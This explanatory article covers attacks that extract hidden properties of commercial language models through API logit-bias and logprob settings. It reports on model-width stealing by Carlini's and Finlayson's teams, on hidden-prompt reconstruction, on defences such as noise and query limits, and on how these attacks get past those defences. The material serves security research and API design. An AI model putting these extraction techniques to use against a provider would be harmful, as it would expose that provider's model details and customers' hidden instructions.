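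An obvious workaround is to use a bias of 100 to make the model choose an obscure token and then read that token's logprob. The API prevents this. According to OpenAI's current API reference, *Create chat completion*, it returns the chosen token's logprob only if the token is among the 20 most likely, and otherwise returns a placeholder value of −9999.

An attacker can still see which token the model picks and search for the bias that makes it pick each token. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack was ten times cheaper when a customer could use logit bias and logprobs together. By that estimate, the cost of finding the widths of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo models would have risen from $200 and $800 to about $2,000 and $8,000, which a competitor could easily afford.

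### What customers lost

The change also broke some ordinary programs. Suppose a customer asks a model a multiple-choice question with five options and wants the probability of each answer. Without any bias, the model might give A 30 percent and B 10 percent, with most of the rest going to openings such as "The". Before the change, the customer could add 100 to the logits of all five letters, which kept the gaps between them the same and made every other token very unlikely. The API then returned 75 percent for A and 25 percent for B.

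After the change, the model still answered with one of the letters, but the visible list could contain "The", or a second version of B with a space in front, instead of the other options. A customer can rescale the scores of the letters that appear in the top 20, but has no scores for the others. The customer who started the second forum thread had a related problem when trying to remove certain tokens from the list and sample from the rest, because the removed tokens kept appearing.

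### Other ways to close the leak

OpenAI's change is close to a defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed, which was to reject any request that uses both logit bias and logprobs. They cited a precedent from 2023, when OpenAI stopped customers from combining logprobs with the echo setting, which had let them see the logprobs of their own prompts.

A provider could go further and remove logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues thought this would work because nobody knew how to recover full outputs without it. Both teams objected that customers rely on the setting, and some researchers use it to imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

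Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a block-list of tokens the model may not use. They wrote that this would still prevent the attack, but that holds only if the API hides logprobs or calculates them before applying the list. Otherwise, banning a token slightly raises the top token's logprob, the same effect they had exploited in an API that allowed only biases of 0 and −1.

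A provider could also limit the number of queries. If each call reveals five logits, a limit of 800 biased calls per prompt would hide any width above 4,000. Carlini and colleagues write that such a limit would hide widths below the threshold, but those would still be revealed. The provider would have to choose the limit without regard to the model's real width, or the limit itself would reveal it. It would also have to track queries across all its customers, because one attacker could open many accounts, and this tracking creates a privacy risk. Instead of setting a fixed limit, the provider could use software to detect suspicious patterns of queries, but researchers have often evaded such detectors.

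The most thorough solution is to change the model. Carlini and colleagues described splitting the final layer into two parts with a nonlinear function between them. The intermediate vector must be longer than the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require more than ten billion numbers in the last matrix. Finlayson and colleagues pointed to models that read and write bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, far less than the width of a typical model, so the final layer no longer restricts the outputs. Such models also avoid some problems that large vocabularies cause, but a provider would have to train a new one from scratch.

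It takes less work to make an existing model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns with small values to the final layer of GPT-2 Small and multiplied them by random numbers. The model then appeared to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768, with little effect on its predictions.

### A vulnerability or a feature

Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a security flaw that should be fixed before publication and could not have been kept secret for long. In their blog post, they stress that the attack worked only because a few providers offered logit bias and conclude that companies should design APIs with security in mind.

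Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call the leak a feature because customers who can detect changes to a model have more reason to trust its provider. They argued that this benefit outweighed the harm to providers. Competitors can't use a model's width to reconstruct its exact final layer or improve their own models. Imitating models and reconstructing prompts were already known threats, and the leak only made them more efficient. They concluded that providers didn't need to change their usual API practices.

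They also doubted that OpenAI's fix would last, because it relied on the attack being expensive. Their shortcut for completing outputs from a known image also works without logprobs. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it reduces a binary search from about 2.7 million calls per output to about 110,000. One person could collect the image and publish it for others to use, but it would become useless as soon as the provider retrained the final layer.

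The two teams disagreed less about the immediate danger than their language suggests. Carlini and colleagues were more worried that someone might extend the attack to the rest of the model. The evidence so far supports Finlayson's team on that point. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* describes a toy network in which 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one matrix beneath the final layer could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries would reveal them. The toy network's inputs used only eight of its 64 dimensions, though, so queries might reveal more of a real model.

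### Recovering hidden prompts

The claim that the leak does little harm looks weaker for hidden prompts. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a program to reconstruct these prompts from logprobs. Their co-author John Morris had led the earlier work on this problem.

The earlier program used the full output from one step of generation, which for GPT-3.5 Turbo meant 100,277 logprobs. Nazir and colleagues needed only about 4,600 per step, roughly the number of dimensions in the model, so they could use many steps at once. This helps because information about part of the prompt may not appear in the model's output until later in its answer.

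They trained their program on two million prompts and measured how often it recovered an unfamiliar prompt word for word:

| Hidden prompts | Llama 2 Chat, best earlier method | Llama 2 Chat, new method | Llama 3 Instruct, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same collection as the training prompts | 23% | 51% | 33% |
| Coding requests | 17% | 60% | 22% |
| Requests from an Anthropic dataset | 7% | 13% | 5% |

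With only one step, the new method recovered 24 percent of the prompts in the first row, so most of the improvement came from the additional steps. The Llama 3 tests used 32 steps and the best Llama 2 results used 64, but Llama 2 was easier to attack even with 32. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 was harder to attack because it had more extensive safety training. If so, newer commercial models may be even harder to attack.

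These experiments ran on open models, where logprobs can be read directly. Nazir and colleagues note that even after the 2024 change, OpenAI's API offered logit bias, a way to make the model always choose its top token, and that token's logprob, which are all the attack needs. But the attack would be slow, because at about 27 calls per logprob, 32 steps on a model the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo would take around four million calls for a single prompt.

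In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that more efficient prompt reconstruction was unlikely to do much damage. A year later, Nazir and colleagues concluded that logprobs were considerably more vulnerable to this kind of attack than previously known. Making the attack cheaper had also made it more accurate. They noted that the same technique could help detect malicious prompts. Still, a company that hides its instructions has more reason to worry about logprobs than one that only wants to hide its model's width.

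### Adding noise

A provider could keep both settings by adding noise. Carlini and colleagues expected enough noise to stop the attack but also make the model less useful. Later studies disagree about how well adding noise works.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* tested noise on a toy model with a width of 64. Even when the noise was as large as the logits, the singular values still revealed the width, because the 64th was about 2.6 times as large as the 65th. The noise did protect the matrix, since the error in the copy grew in proportion to the noise.

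In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) got a different result on Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096. Adding 0.1 to half the logits, chosen differently for each prompt, did not hide the width, but adding 1 did. The results probably differ because a real model has many weak directions that noise can mask, while the toy model's directions were all fairly strong, so the Mistral-7B result is the better guide to commercial models.

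An attacker can also undermine fresh random noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. About 40 repetitions were enough in Boyle and colleagues' tests. Averaging would probably also expose the decoy dimensions that Carlini's team added to GPT-2 Small. Boyle and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the noise from the model's internal vector and a secret key, so the same prompt always gets the same noise.

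They took this idea from watermarking, which marks a model's text by making small, secret changes to its token scores. Watermarks often base those changes on the last few tokens. Choosing the noise that way would fail here because an attacker could end every prompt with the same words and get the same noise each time, which would add at most one direction to the space the outputs span.

Other forms of noise failed in less obvious ways. Boyle and colleagues tried sorting the noise so that the likeliest tokens received the largest amounts, to preserve the model's ranking, but the sorted noise alone revealed the width. Multiplying the logits by random factors of up to 11 badly damaged the model's answers without hiding the width.

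Their preferred defence applies a function called softplus, which keeps the tokens in order but squeezes low scores together, and then adds noise to a quarter of the scores. It withstood every attack they tried. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 57.8 to 56.6 percent. With the same noise but without softplus, it fell to 55.3 percent.

On average, the defence moved about half of the total probability from some tokens to others, while the same noise alone moved about 14 percent. The model's top choices mostly stayed the same, so its answers remained good, but a customer who wanted to know how confident the model was would get badly distorted figures. The defence would also defeat the audits that Finlayson's team proposed.

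### Estimating width without logit bias

In July 2026, Ellis, Wang and colleagues showed in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that an attacker can learn something about a model's size without logit bias or a list of top tokens. They assumed an API that returns only the logprob of each generated token. They tested their method, NightVision, on 32 open models with widths from 576 to 4,096.

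The estimates were off by 23 percent on average. Four were exactly right and 12 were within 10 percent, but the worst were off by between 49 and 64 percent. For mixture-of-experts models, the average error was only 9 percent. Ellis and colleagues also measured response times, which let them estimate the number of layers and the total number of parameters. For models with at least three billion parameters, those estimates were off by about 50 percent.

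These estimates are much less precise than those of 2024, when Carlini's team got all five of OpenAI's widths exactly right. Getting within 30 percent of the true width also took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the team's most restricted logprob attack. A typical target required about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. A competitor might learn as much from public benchmark scores. Removing logit bias would therefore stop the precise attack, as Finlayson and colleagues expected, but someone with a large budget could still estimate a model's size.

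### What OpenAI's API offers now

Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers no longer let customers bias logits, and Boyle and colleagues write that major models no longer accept the queries behind the 2024 attack. The first claim is too broad for OpenAI. In December 2026, OpenAI's help page still explained how to use logit bias on "supported" models, with the same range of −100 to 100. The API reference also lists logprobs for up to 20 tokens. According to the reference, support varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models, and the details are in a separate guide.

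Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed both settings as unsupported on reasoning models in its 2025 documentation. Customers have reported their own tests in two forum threads, *Temperature in GPT-5 models* and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*:

| Model | Logit bias | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| gpt-5-chat-latest | Accepted | Rejected |
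| GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off | Not reported | Worked at first, then caused errors |
| GPT-5.4 | Not reported | Generated token only |

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have reasoning turned off by default, which may explain why they returned logprobs when earlier reasoning models didn't. The API reference lists GPT-6 Astra but doesn't specify whether the model accepts either setting.

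OpenAI has scheduled the GPT-3.5 Turbo chat versions that the two teams measured for shutdown in September and October 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which developers have used when newer models rejected these settings, are due to follow in January 2027.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that providers may have restricted their APIs because of the 2024 attacks. That fits the March 2024 change, but the evidence is weaker for the reasoning models. Microsoft's list of settings those models don't support also includes the old setting for limiting answer length, which is unrelated to the leak, and OpenAI's reference gives no security reason for the differences between models.

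NightVision uses only logprobs, which customers reported getting from GPT-5.4, but it has to read them for thousands of different tokens per prompt. If OpenAI applies its −9999 rule to GPT-5.4, an attacker could read the logprobs of no more than 20 tokens.
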